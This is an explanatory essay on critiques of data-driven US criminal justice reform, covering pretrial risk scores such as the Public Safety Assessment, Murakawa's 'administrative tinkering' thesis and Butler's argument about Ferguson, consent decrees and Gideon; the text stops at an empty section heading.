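# Critiques of data-driven criminal justice reform, and the replies to them

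## What is data-driven criminal justice reform?

Data-driven criminal justice reform is the effort to make American policing, courts and prisons fairer, and less reliant on jail, by giving statistics to the officials who make decisions. It grew quickly in the 2010s. Its best-known product is the risk assessment tool, a formula or checklist that uses facts about a person to score their chance of being rearrested or missing court. A judge deciding whether to release someone before trial may consider the score alongside the charge and the lawyers' arguments. Supporters expected the scores to curb judges' biases and reduce the number of people in jail. Critics doubt that they do either, and some think the scores make the system harder to change.

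### Who is in jail and prison

In *Mass Incarceration*, Sawyer, Nam-Sonenstein and Wagner (2026) count nearly 2 million people behind bars in the United States on a given day. They work for the Prison Policy Initiative, an advocacy group that wants fewer people in prison, and they assemble the total themselves because no government agency publishes one. Some of the figures are old, with those for state prisons dating from the end of 2023. The incarceration rate is 580 per 100,000 residents, which Sawyer and Wagner (2026) rank above that of any other independent democracy. Black Americans make up 14 percent of residents and 42 percent of people in prisons and jails.

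Prisons mostly hold people serving sentences for felonies. Jails, which counties and cities run, mostly hold people who have not been convicted of the charge that put them there. People enter prison about 472,300 times a year and jail more than 7.6 million times. About 465,000 people are in pretrial detention, held in custody while they wait for trial. Unconvicted people account for all of the net growth in jail populations since 1997.

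The most recent growth in the national total has a different cause. According to the Prison Policy Initiative's *New Mass Incarceration* (2026), almost all of it came from a 58 percent rise in the number of people held by Immigration and Customs Enforcement between 2025 and 2026. Immigration detention is a civil system, separate from the criminal courts that the reformers set out to change.

### Where data tools enter, and why bail came first

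Data tools now inform most of the decisions in a criminal case. In policing, some departments have used software to forecast where crime will occur. New Jersey gives officers a preliminary risk score at arrest, which informs the choice between a summons, which sends the person home with a court date, and a warrant, which sends the person to jail until a first hearing. Judges consult scores at that hearing and sometimes again at sentencing, and parole boards consult them when considering release. Sentencing and parole tools make predictions over a longer period than pretrial tools, estimating whether someone will commit a crime in the coming months or years. COMPAS, a widely used example, draws partly on interviews and sorts people by risk into ten groups of equal size.

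Bail attracted the most attention. Money bail is a sum that an accused person must pay or pledge to get out of jail before trial, on the theory that the risk of losing it will bring the person back to court. In practice, release depends on wealth. The median bail for a felony is $10,000, which Sawyer and colleagues equate with eight months' income for the typical person who stays in jail because they can't pay, implying an income of about $15,000 a year. On one day in 2012, according to New Jersey Courts, 12 percent of the people in the state's county jails, more than 1,500 in all, were there because they could not post $2,500 or less. Defendants accused of violent crimes could be released if they had the money.

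There is also little evidence that money bail brings people back to court or protects the public. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* cites two studies in which people who owed nothing up front came back to court as often as people who had to pay first. Nearly all states keep the money only when a defendant misses court, not when police arrest the defendant again, so it is hard to see how bail could protect the public. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research has a stake in the matter, because it promotes a risk tool as the alternative. Detention itself also seems to do harm. A 2025 study by DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque, which the group summarizes in its *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2025*, compared people who spent more than a week in jail before trial with people who left within a day. The longer stay raised the odds of missing court or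 of arrest by roughly 50 percent, and the odds of conviction by 36 percent.

A court that stops using money bail still has to decide whom to release and on what terms. Risk scores offered a way to do that without asking how much money defendants had, which is how bail reform became linked with data tools.

### How the Public Safety Assessment works

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one of the most common pretrial tools. According to the Center for Effective Public Policy (2025), which helps courts adopt the PSA, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed it in 2013 using data from 750,000 cases. It covers three outcomes. Failure to appear (FTA) means the person misses a pretrial hearing and the court responds, usually with a warrant. New criminal arrest (NCA) means police arrest the person during release, whether or not a conviction follows. New violent criminal arrest (NVCA) is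 an NCA for a violent offense.

Nobody interviews the defendant. Court staff look up nine facts in official databases, and the Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) tells them to use adult records only. Race and income are not among the nine. A missed hearing counts even if the court later dismissed the case. Each fact then earns points, which Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out in full:

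| Fact about the defendant | FTA points | NCA points | NVCA points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current charge is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge was pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
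| Prior violent convictions: one or two / three or more | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Missed hearings in past two years: one / two or more | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |

Staff convert the FTA and NCA totals to scores from 1 to 6. On the FTA scale, 0 points gives a score of 1, 1 point gives 2, 2 points give 3, 3 or 4 give 4, 5 or 6 give 5, and 7 give 6. On the NCA scale, 0 points gives a score of 1, 1 or 2 points give 2, 3 or 4 give 3, 5 or 6 give 4, 7 or 8 give 5, and 9 or more give 6. A defendant with 4 or more NVCA points gets a "violence flag."

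Ray, an invented defendant, is 24. Police in New Jersey arrest him for a theft large enough to count as an indictable crime. He has one misdemeanor conviction, for which he served no time. Ten months ago he missed a hearing in that case, and the judge issued a warrant. He is also on release while a separate charge is pending.

For failure to appear (FTA), Ray gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing. The total of 4 converts to an FTA score of 4. For new arrest (NCA), he gets 3 points for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanor and 1 for the missed hearing. The total of 5 converts to an NCA score of 4. His NVCA total of 2 is too low for a flag.

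These numbers describe groups of people with similar records. Lovins and Magnuson (2026) point out in *Evidence to Move Forward* that such a tool does not give the probability that one particular person will miss court or be rearrested. In New Jersey's 2023 cohort, 10.9 percent of people on pretrial release with an NCA score of 1 faced a new charge, compared with 66.2 percent of those with a score of 6. The violence flag separates people less well than its name suggests, since about 20 percent of flagged defendants faced a new violent charge.

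### From score to recommendation to decision

Each jurisdiction uses a decision framework, a locally chosen table, to turn a risk score into a recommendation such as release, supervise or detain. New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) has twelve steps, starting with the charge. For murder and some other offenses, the recommendation is "No Release" whatever the score. A 6 on either scale also leads to "No Release" if the charge is serious enough for detention, and so does a violence flag combined with a violent charge. Staff place everyone else on a grid with the FTA score on one side and the NCA score on the other.

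Ray's two scores of 4 put him at monitoring level 2, which means one phone call and one meeting a month with pretrial staff. Without the pending charge, he would score 4 and 2 and drop to level 1, which requires only a monthly call. If he were 22 instead of 24, he would score 4 and 5 and rise to level 3, with a call and a meeting every other week.

Other changes would alter the recommendation but not the scores. If police had also charged Ray with carrying a handgun without a permit, both his scores would still be 4, but the New Jersey framework moves that charge up one level, to level 3. If he had two unresolved cases from separate arrests, the framework would recommend no release, even though the PSA gives the same 3 points for one pending charge as for several. Local officials wrote those rules, which are not based on the 750,000 cases behind the formula.

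The tool's sponsors now discourage frameworks of this kind. In *Responsible Use of the PSA*, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research urges courts to replace them with a "release conditions matrix," which a judge consults only after deciding to release someone. The group says the matrix should contain no recommendation to detain, no bail amounts, no automatic increases for particular charges, and no orange or red cells, which might alarm judges. New Jersey's 2024 version still has the increases, the "No Release" recommendations and the red cells. Multnomah County, Oregon, which includes Portland, is much closer to the newer advice. Its judges use the scores only to set the intensity of monitoring, and the county does not show them the violence flag, which it regards as unreliable. A defendant with the highest score on both scales gets a "No Release" recommendation in New Jersey, but weekly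 phone calls and perhaps a monthly visit in Multnomah County.

The judge does not have to follow any of this. New Jersey judges hear from the prosecutor and the defense, who both have the PSA results. According to a brochure from New Jersey Courts, a judge may detain a defendant until trial only if the prosecutor asks for it. Ray's judge could release him with no monitoring, adopt level 2, choose something stricter, or, on the prosecutor's motion, hold a detention hearing about a week later. In both the Multnomah and New Jersey systems, a person makes the final decision, which matters when measuring the tools' effects.

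### Who promoted the tools

The Arnold foundation belongs to John Arnold, a former energy trader, and his wife Laura, a lawyer. Their current organization, Arnold Ventures, manages the foundation. Arnold Ventures gives the PSA away and, according to Good Morning America, supports Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the group that helps courts install the tool. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) presents the tool as "neutral information" for judges.

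Politicians of both parties took up the idea. In 2017 Senators Kamala Harris, a Democrat, and Rand Paul, a Republican, introduced the Pretrial Integrity and Safety Act, which proposed to replace money bail with risk assessment. Congress did not pass it, but states acted on their own. A 2014 New Jersey law, now in the New Jersey Revised Statutes as *Statewide Pretrial Services Program; risk assessment instrument* (2022), requires staff to assess each eligible defendant whom police bring in on a warrant and make a recommendation to the court. In 2019 California's legislature funded pilot projects to increase pretrial release and, according to Sacramento County Probation (2022), to expand the use of risk assessment tools whose factors and weights are public.

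Ben Green's critical paper *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (2020) identifies two promises behind this enthusiasm. One is that a score will make decisions less biased, because it treats the same record the same way whoever the judge is. The other is that scores will mean less jail, because they show how many defendants a court can safely release. Arnold Ventures has made both promises, and its stated goal is a system that "dramatically reduces the use of pretrial detention."

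Use of the tools spread quickly. According to Green, 10 percent of Americans lived in a jurisdiction with a pretrial risk tool in 2013, and 25 percent did in 2017. A 2019 scan of 91 jurisdictions found that more than two-thirds had one. There is no equally good current national figure, but Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists four whole states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and about 150 counties and cities that use the PSA, one of these tools. Three of those counties and cities adopted it in 2026. The total for all risk tools is higher, since many places use a different one. New York City has its own eight-factor assessment, and CJA's *Updating the Data* (2026) describes a March update to the court-attendance data behind it.

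### The dispute

The national mood has changed since the Harris-Paul bill. Ofer's *Criminal Justice Reform Didn't End — It Decentralized* (2026) describes a federal government that has turned sharply punitive while the states continue with reform. The Vera Institute of Justice's *State-Level Criminal Justice Progress in 2026* counts 425 reform laws in 45 states and Washington, DC, this year. Vera campaigns for such laws and defines them broadly. It also reports that Iowa, Kansas and Missouri passed sentencing laws that will enlarge their prisons.

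The argument over data tools is about the purpose of reform. The political scientist Naomi Murakawa, the law professor Paul Butler and Green contend that such reforms adjust procedure but leave the carceral state (the police, courts, jails, prisons and supervision agencies, and the laws and politics that sustain them) as large and as racially concentrated as before, and perhaps easier to defend. Many data scientists and reformers reply that a better rule could let some people in jail go home now, and that those people should not have to wait for a transformation that may never come.

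## What did Naomi Murakawa mean by administrative tinkering?

The phrase comes from *The First Civil Right: How Liberals Built Prison America* (2014), Murakawa's history of federal crime policy since the 1940s. She argues that liberals who wanted to protect Black Americans from racist officials helped to build American prisons by writing rules to control what officials could do. The usual account blames the growth of prisons on conservative politicians who won white votes by campaigning on crime. "Administrative tinkering" is Murakawa's term for the liberals' kind of reform, which changes how officials decide but not how many people they punish, or whom.

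### How liberals defined racism

According to The Nation's *How White Liberals Used Civil Rights to Create More Prisons*, a review of the book, Murakawa divides postwar politicians into race conservatives and race liberals. Race conservatives thought Black people were inferior by nature or culture. Race liberals thought racism was real but came from the prejudice of individual white people, which could corrupt an otherwise sound institution. Murakawa argues that both camps assumed Black people were prone to crime. Conservatives blamed Black people's nature, and liberals blamed the damage done by prejudice. Both could therefore treat civil rights as part of crime policy.

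Liberals first reasoned in response to white violence that if the trouble with an institution is prejudiced officials, the remedy is to give them less room to act on their prejudice. In 1943 alone, 47 cities had 242 racial battles, most of which white people started, according to History News Network's *Liberal Punishment*, another review. President Truman's civil rights committee responded in 1947 with a report, *To Secure These Rights*. The committee blamed racial violence on individual prejudice and too much local discretion, and it wanted the federal government to train local police and supervise their procedures.

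Murakawa objects that the committee condemned killing and imprisonment only when they happened without due process, which left the state free to do both as long as it followed the rules. Liberals set out to correct "the lawlessness, not the lethality, of racial violence," she writes. She finds the same reasoning in the 1960s, when President Johnson responded to Black uprisings by asking for federal money for police and prisons as well as schools, and again after the prison riots of the 1970s. Each time, police and prisons gained more money and a stronger claim to be fair.

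### The federal sentencing guidelines

Murakawa's best-known example is the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. Before it, a federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum, and a parole board later decided how much of it the person would serve. Two people convicted of the same crime, with the same record, could get very different terms. Senator Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, spent most of a decade on a bill to end this, and liberals hoped that less discretion would mean less racial bias. Conservatives such as Senator Strom Thurmond also backed the bill because they thought judges and parole boards were too lenient. The Act, which President Reagan signed, abolished federal parole and set up a commission to write sentencing guidelines that had to be "entirely neutral" as to race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status. The guidelines took effect in November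 1987.

The guidelines are a grid like the one New Jersey uses for pretrial release, but each cell contains a range of months in prison. The grid has 43 levels for the seriousness of the offense and six categories for criminal history. Suppose two people each rob a bank of a few thousand dollars, without a weapon or a death threat, and plead guilty. Under recent versions of the guidelines, robbery starts at level 20, the bank adds 2, and the plea takes off 3, so both are at level 19. One has no record and faces 30 to 37 months. The other has served three prison terms for theft, each longer than 13 months and worth 3 points. Those nine points put that person in the fourth category, at 46 to 57 months. The calculation doesn't include race. But if police and prosecutors pursued the second person more readily in the past because of race, that history now adds about a year and a half of prison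 time.

Judges had to stay within the range in most cases until 2005, when the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. The commission's fifteen-year review, published in 2004, found that the guidelines had narrowed sentencing differences between judges, which was the stated aim. It also found that the typical person convicted of a federal felony in 2002 would serve about four years, twice as long as in 1984. Average sentences for Black and white defendants had been fairly close before the guidelines, but a wide gap then opened and was widest in the 1990s.

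It is less clear that the guidelines caused this. They are different from federal mandatory minimums, though The Nation's reviewer treats the two as the same. Congress writes a mandatory minimum into a criminal statute, and with few exceptions a judge cannot go below it, whatever the guidelines recommend. In 1986, after the Act passed but before the guidelines took effect, Congress set a five-year minimum for selling 5 grams of crack cocaine or 500 grams of powder cocaine. Most federal crack defendants were Black. The commission then built its drug levels around those amounts. For someone with no record, five grams of crack carried a guideline range of 63 to 78 months, just above the 60-month minimum.

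After that, nobody could cleanly separate the effects of the grid from those of the minimums. The 1984 Act also lengthened the time people served by ending parole. But the minimums look like the larger cause of the racial gap. In 1995 the commission proposed treating crack and powder alike, and Congress rejected the proposal. The 2004 review concluded that revising the crack thresholds would do more to close the gap than any other single change.

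This weakens the claim that neutral rules caused the harm by themselves, since the same grid with milder numbers would have produced shorter sentences. It supports a narrower version of Murakawa's argument. The commission could make sentences consistent, but Congress decided how harsh they would be, and a consistent system applied that harshness to everyone sentenced under it.

### Scale and racial concentration

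Murakawa writes that administrative tinkering "does not confront the damning features of the American carceral state," which she identifies as "its scale and its racial concentration." Green later used the sentence in his argument against risk scores.

Scale means the number of people the system holds or controls. In *Racial Innocence*, a review of research on law and punishment, Murakawa (2019) reports that the incarceration rate rose from 161 per 100,000 residents in 1972 to a peak of 760 in 2007. Today's rate of 580 is lower but still more than three times the 1972 rate. Murakawa also counts about 6.8 million people behind bars or on probation or parole, and about 20 million with a felony conviction. Rules about discretion do not limit these totals, because a guideline could double every sentence in the country and still be consistent.

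Murakawa argues that two changes since the 1970s did the most to raise incarceration. Felony arrests became more likely to end in prison, and people sent to prison served longer. Reversing those changes would mean repealing mandatory minimums and abolishing life sentences, among other things. She also reports that incarceration would have quadrupled over about 35 years even without a single drug conviction. That is a problem for reformers who focus on drug offenses, and it limits how much of the national increase the crack laws can explain.

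Racial concentration means the share of all this that falls on Black Americans. About 8 percent of American adults have a felony conviction, compared with 33 percent of Black men. The consequences continue after conviction. Murakawa cites an experiment by the sociologist Devah Pager on how employers responded to applicants for entry-level jobs. White applicants with a criminal record heard back 17 percent of the time. Black applicants heard back 14 percent of the time without a record and 5 percent with one.

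Sentencing guidelines address unequal treatment of similar cases, which is a different problem from concentration. A court could give identical sentences to Black and white defendants with the same charge and record and still imprison Black residents at several times the white rate, because the charges and records were unequal before the defendants reached court. Murakawa therefore uses the geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore's definition of racism, which centers on "group-differentiated vulnerability to premature death" and does not require anyone to intend the result.

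### Racial innocence

Courts and many researchers use a narrower definition of racism. They treat institutions as free of racism unless someone proves intentional bias, a practice Murakawa and the sociologist Katherine Beckett (2010) called "racial innocence." Discrimination law generally requires a plaintiff to show that someone meant to discriminate and that this bias changed the outcome at an identifiable moment. The leading criminal case is *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Warren McCleskey, a Black man on death row in Georgia, presented statistics showing that people who killed white victims were much more likely to be sentenced to death. The Supreme Court held that the statistics did not prove a discriminatory purpose or an effect on his own case.

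Plaintiffs rarely have evidence that would meet this standard. Those who challenged New York City's stop-and-frisk policing won in 2013 because they had statistics and could also show that senior officers had named young Black and Hispanic people as targets.

Murakawa and Beckett criticize social scientists for copying the courts. Researchers typically begin by assuming no racism, adjust for criminal record and the seriousness of the charge, and count only the remaining racial gap as possible discrimination. The criminologist Alfred Blumstein used a related method, comparing the racial makeup of arrests with that of prisons. He concluded that differences in arrests accounted for 80 percent of the racial disproportion in prisons in 1979 and 76 percent in 1991. Other researchers put the figure for 2004 at 61 percent.

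Murakawa replies that arrests and records result from unequal policing, so a study that adjusts for them hides part of the inequality it is meant to measure. That seems right for drug crime, where officers choose which streets to search. The reply is weaker for murder, because police do not choose how many people are killed, and Blumstein's argument was mostly about serious offenses like murder.

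By 2019 Murakawa had widened the idea of racial innocence to include the long American habit of treating Blackness as a sign of criminality. She also included what she calls liberal reformism, in which officials absorb a protest movement by adopting a mild version of its demands. One of her examples is implicit-bias training for police, which treats racism as an error in an officer's thinking that a class can correct. The evidence that such training works for more than two or three months is limited and conflicting. Risk tools, in her words, "magnify the penology of racial innocence," because their designers have to sort facts into racial and nonracial ones and put criminal history in the second group.

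Murakawa (2020), in *Mass Incarceration Is Dead, Long Live the Carceral State!*, extended the argument to the period when politicians of both parties had begun to condemn mass incarceration. She counts risk-assessment tools as part of the carceral state, along with electronic shackles, the ankle monitors that about 80,000 people were then wearing. "Calls for less incarceration often rely on more carceral tools," she writes. She also cites Beckett and colleagues, who analyzed reforms from 2000 to 2012 and found that advocates of shorter sentences for nonviolent crimes often promised to spend the savings on longer sentences for violent crimes.

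The essay reviews three books, two of which supply evidence for her view. Issa Kohler-Hausmann studied New York City's misdemeanor courts. Police made 251,000 misdemeanor arrests in the city in 2010, up from 65,000 in 1980, yet by the 2010s about half of the cases ended in dismissal. Conviction counts alone would have made the system look lenient. Kohler-Hausmann also watched what defendants went through before the dismissal: hours of silent waiting, repeated court dates, and treatment programs they had to finish to prove they could follow rules.

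Heather Schoenfeld's history of Florida is closer to Murakawa's original thesis. Prisoners sued over overcrowding and won a court order in 1975. The state could comply by releasing people or building prisons, and it eventually built them. Legislators later raised penalties for repeat offenders. The prisoners' victory helped justify new prisons, so the link between reform and prison growth is easier to see here than with the sentencing guidelines. One state's history is not enough to establish how often this happens, but Murakawa cites research finding that lawsuits over prison conditions tended to raise state incarceration rates between 1971 and 1996.

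### A test in Miami-Dade County

If Murakawa and Beckett are right about research methods, a study that drops the usual assumptions should find a larger racial gap. Omori, Early and Torres (2025), in *A theoretical and empirical critique of racial innocence in sentencing*, tried this with records of 86,340 adult felony arrests in Miami-Dade County, Florida, from 2012 to 2015. Marisa Omori and the American Civil Liberties Union of Florida had collected the records from the court clerk. The study measured whether the court sentenced the person to jail or prison.

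The researchers began with the standard method, using only the 39,781 cases that ended in conviction. They estimated how race affected the chance of incarceration after adjusting for charge, criminal record, pretrial detention, income, age and other facts. For defendants who were average in every other respect, the predicted chance was 24.4 percent if they were Black and 21.1 percent if they were white, a gap of about 3 points. Studies commonly find gaps of this size, and some earlier ones found none.

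Next the researchers changed the assumptions. They first kept the same model but gave each group its own averages instead of shared ones. Black defendants had more serious records on average (64.5 percent had a prior felony arrest, against 51.9 percent of white defendants), and the predicted gap grew to more than 6 points. When they started from everyone police had arrested, the prediction was 24.9 percent for Black people and 18.4 percent for white people. Finally, they compared neighborhoods instead of individuals. The Black incarceration rate was 1.40 times the white rate, compared with 1.15 times in the standard model.

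Omori and colleagues conclude that the usual assumptions hide about half of the inequality. The arithmetic supports this, but what the hidden half consists of is open to dispute. The first change leaves the estimated effect of race itself the same, and the additional 3 points come from differences in records, charges and pretrial detention. Murakawa would call those differences part of the racism, while Blumstein would attribute many of them to differences in offending. Because the data begin at arrest, they cannot show who is right.

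The second change is surprising because Black arrestees were less likely than comparable white arrestees to be convicted. Bias at the conviction stage therefore does not explain the wider gap, most of which again seems to come from unequal records and charges. The lower likelihood of conviction fits other research, cited by Omori and colleagues, suggesting that court officials sometimes correct for over-policing. If that happened in Miami, the arrests were a poor baseline, much as Murakawa says.

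Some of the numbers also call for caution. About 28 percent of the arrests led to incarceration and 46 percent to conviction, which implies that courts locked up roughly 60 percent of the people they convicted. The standard model predicts only 21 to 24 percent, so the comparisons between methods are more useful than the percentages. The neighborhood rates count people by where police arrested them but divide by the number of residents, which could distort the rates where people were arrested away from home.

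### Did liberals build the prisons?

Reviewers who admired the book still doubted its subtitle. History News Network's reviewer was not convinced that liberal ideas about law and order were necessary for mass incarceration, but agreed that liberalism was unlikely to undo it. The Nation's reviewer complained that Murakawa relied almost entirely on the congressional record and so left out private prison companies, which lobbied and gave money to members of Congress, and Democrats who raised sentences because they feared looking soft on crime. On this view, the liberal theory of fairness made the laws easier to pass and defend but was not the main reason politicians wanted them.

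John Clegg and Adaner Usmani pose a more basic challenge in "The Economic Origins of Mass Incarceration," published in the socialist journal *Catalyst* in 2019. They argue that prisons grew in response to a real rise in violent crime in the 1960s. Black and white Southerners had left the land for cities just as industrial jobs were disappearing, and the United States did little to redistribute money to the places where poverty was concentrated. As violence rose, the public demanded action, and thousands of state and local officials responded with punishment, the means available to them. Clegg and Usmani attribute all of this to "the underdevelopment of American social democracy." They give much less weight to race than to class, and less to Congress than to local government.

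Spectre's *Materializing Race* (2020), a Marxist critique of their article, objects that no one can separate the economic causes from the racial ones. Politicians of the 1960s talked about crime, civil rights and communism together. The labor movement, which might have won a stronger welfare state, was divided by race. Leaders of the main union federation threatened to expel A. Philip Randolph, a Black union leader, from its executive council after he condemned racism. *Materializing Race* concedes that the federal government gets too much attention, since state and local systems do most of the policing and jailing. This is also a problem for Murakawa, because federal prisons hold only about a tenth of the people behind bars, so the 1984 Act can have directly caused only a small part of the national increase.

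The third book in Murakawa's 2020 essay also complicates her earlier account. James Forman Jr.'s *Locking Up Our Own* is a history of Washington, DC, where Black leaders opposed a white councilman's proposal to reduce marijuana penalties in 1975. A 1982 ballot initiative there imposed mandatory minimums for drug and gun crimes. The city was about 70 percent Black, and its residents feared heroin and guns. Murakawa accepts this history and stresses that the same leaders had asked for jobs, housing and schools as well as police, but got mostly police.

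Forman's evidence is hard to fit into a story about white liberals and their theory of prejudice, and it lends some support to Clegg and Usmani's emphasis on violence. It weakens the argument about tinkering less. If poverty and violence drove the growth of prisons, a fairer sentencing grid would not have stopped it either. Murakawa and her critics on the left disagree about who built the system, but they all think shrinking it will take much more than better procedure. Paul Butler goes further and denies that the system is broken.

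## Why does Paul Butler say the system is working as intended?

Butler, who teaches at Georgetown University, built his argument around Ferguson, Missouri, where a police officer killed Michael Brown, an unarmed Black teenager, in August 2014. The Justice Department investigated the city's police and reported violence and widespread arrests of Black residents for petty offenses. In *The System Is Working the Way It Is Supposed to*, first published in 2016, Butler (2020) argues that much of this conduct is legal and that American policing is supposed to work this way, whereas a reformer would naturally see the findings as malfunctions.

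### What the law allows

Butler's evidence is a line of Supreme Court cases, which McLeod summarizes in *Confronting the Carceral State* (2016). *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) lets an officer stop and frisk a pedestrian on reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause. *Whren v. United States* (1996) lets an officer use a minor traffic violation as a pretext for stopping a driver. Under *Atwater v. City of Lago Vista* (2001), the officer may then arrest the driver for the violation, and under *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the officer may use deadly force in some circumstances if the driver resists. An officer who uses these powers mostly on Black people can stay within the law at every step.

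Butler (2018), in *Equal Protection and White Supremacy*, also says the Court intends this result. His evidence is that the justices could foresee it. In *Terry*, they heard warnings that police would use stop-and-frisk to humiliate Black people. Gail Atwater went to jail over a seatbelt violation that carried a maximum fine of $50, and in her case civil rights groups told the Court that police would not use the power to make such arrests mainly on "soccer moms" like her. The Court expanded police power in both cases. Butler concedes that his argument may sound too conspiratorial.

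Foreseeing an effect is different from wanting it. A city that builds a highway knows that people will die on it, but nobody thinks the city built it to kill them. Butler's argument can hold without the claim about motive, though. If officials know what a rule does to Black men, could change it, and keep it for fifty years, it is misleading to call the results a malfunction.

Butler's thesis goes too far where the police conduct was illegal. The Ferguson investigators and the judge who ruled against New York's stop-and-frisk policing in 2013 both found constitutional violations. Butler replies that such findings take too much work to be common. The Ferguson investigation took 100 person-days on site and a review of 35,000 pages of police records, and the New York case took a two-month trial.

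### Pattern-or-practice investigations

Butler tests his view on one of the most popular legal remedies for police abuse. Since 1994 the Justice Department has been able to investigate and sue police departments that engage in a "pattern or practice" of unconstitutional conduct. Investigations usually take about a year, and many end in a consent decree, a reform agreement that a court enforces. According to PBS, the Obama administration opened 25 investigations, and all but a few led to promises of reform.

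Butler calls some of these reforms "stopgap measures" that help a little but leave the larger problem in place. Case law limits what they can do. A decree can make officers record their reasons for a stop, but a judge has little to correct if the stop was lawful. Butler thinks poor and Black people need to be "stopped less, arrested less, prosecuted less, incarcerated less."

Butler's main example is Los Angeles, which agreed to a consent decree in 2000. McLeod reports that police there made more stops and arrests after the federal intervention. Pedestrian stops rose from 178,998 in 2003 to 274,950 in 2005, according to Benigno, of the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California. Benigno calls this an 80 percent increase, but the increase in these counts is 54 percent.

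It is doubtful that the reform caused the increase. *Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) examines what happened when the Los Angeles police came under tighter formal oversight in 1998 and looser oversight in late 2002. Arrests relative to crime fell by 40 percent and then returned to their old level. Arrests for drugs and prostitution fell by almost half before rebounding. Officers called their response "drive and wave." Arrests by the county sheriff's department did not follow this pattern, even at stations surrounded by areas the city police covered, so a regional trend probably doesn't explain the drop and rebound. The federal decree was still in force when arrests rebounded, but another form of accountability had just weakened, and a new police chief had recently started.

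For about four years, closer oversight did reduce arrests, which is what Butler says reform should do. But crime victims may have wanted some of the arrests that police didn't make.

Evidence from other cities is mixed. A 2020 study reported by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2020) found that consent decrees reduced killings by police only where a court appointed a monitor. The Bulwark's *Consent Decrees for Police Reform* describes a Vera Institute study of Pittsburgh, which found that accountability largely kept improving after federal officials left. Vera's researchers gave much of the credit to a capable police chief, which other cities may not have.

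The remedy also depends on who runs the Justice Department. The first Trump administration opened one new investigation. The second began with two January memos abandoning consent decrees, according to Law360's *Trump DOJ's Shift Threatens To Upend Police Reform*. Federal settlements have not stopped entirely, though. *DOJ reaches settlement with Mississippi police department* (Bates, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the department reached an out-of-court agreement with the small, majority-Black city of Lexington. Investigators had found in 2024 that police there made low-level arrests to raise money and jailed people who couldn't pay their fines. The agreement covers fines, bail, searches and force, so it could reduce the jail population if the city complies.

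### Gideon and the legitimation argument

Butler's more serious charge is that reform can get in the way of larger change through legitimation, meaning that it makes an institution look fair and so weakens the pressure to change it. He developed this argument most fully in an essay on *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the Supreme Court decision that gave poor defendants facing prison a right to a lawyer.

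After Clarence Earl Gideon won at the Supreme Court, he had a new trial with a lawyer, and a jury acquitted him in less than an hour. Butler (2013) argues in *Poor People Lose* that the Court's decision improved the image of the whole system. Prosecutors who brought most of their cases against people without lawyers would have looked like bullies. Once rich and poor defendants both had lawyers, a prison full of poor people looked more like the result of their own choices.

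Political energy then went into enforcing the right to counsel, which is hard because nobody can say exactly what it requires. Courts have found no violation where the defense lawyer slept through parts of the trial or used heroin and cocaine during it. Butler once helped challenge a Georgia county that gave death penalty cases to the lowest bidder, but the trial judge rejected the claim. He also complains that the *Yale Law Journal* gave an entire issue, which included his own essay, to *Gideon*'s fiftieth anniversary but had never given one to mass incarceration.

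Meanwhile, the imprisonment rate rose from about 126 per 100,000 people in 1960 to 504 in 2008. These figures leave out local jails, so they are lower than the incarceration rates Murakawa uses. The share of defendants who were poor rose from 43 percent around the time of the decision to about 80 percent. Butler puts the ratio of Black to white incarceration rates at two to one from the 1920s through the 1970s and seven to one by the late 2000s.

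Some of these comparisons are shaky. Courts measure poverty partly to decide who gets a free lawyer, so *Gideon* may have led them to count more defendants as poor. The two-to-one racial ratio also looks too low. Butler gives a Black incarceration rate of about 660 per 100,000 in 1960, more than five times the national imprisonment rate. His figure may include people in jail, but jails would have had to hold far more people than prisons for a two-to-one ratio to be right. Racial disparity probably widened, but by less than he says.

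Butler argues that *Gideon* made the growth in incarceration look more legitimate and weakened resistance to it. He does not claim that the decision caused the growth, and nothing above shows that it did. The Black incarceration rate fell slightly between 1960 and 1970, and he dates the prison boom to about two decades after the decision. He accepts the usual explanation that the war on drugs and tough-on-crime politics caused it.

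He also argues that better lawyers would not have prevented it. The most favorable study he cites found that public defenders in Philadelphia murder cases reduced their clients' time in prison by 24 percent, compared with individually appointed lawyers. Another study found that lawyers' skill made no difference in ordinary trials. Butler writes that even if every sentence in the country fell by 24 percent, American punishment would still be the harshest in the world. That may be so, but a cut of that size would eventually mean over 300,000 fewer people behind bars at today's numbers.

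Other scholars agree that rights often accomplish little directly but disagree about their effect on politics. The law professor Kimberlé Crenshaw faults critics of rights for overlooking how the civil rights movement mobilized Black Americans and led to new demands. Michael Klarman studied four early Supreme Court decisions on Southern trials, including one against all-white juries and one against confessions obtained by torture. The decisions changed little in practice, but he thinks they may have persuaded Black Southerners that change was possible and given them something to organize around.

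William Stuntz, another legal scholar, thought rights and punishment grew together because legislators responded to the new procedural rights by writing harsher criminal laws, which made convictions easier again. If he was right, *Gideon* and similar decisions contributed to the prison boom more directly than Butler claims, and public satisfaction with the courts played little part.

### The exchange with Judith Resnik

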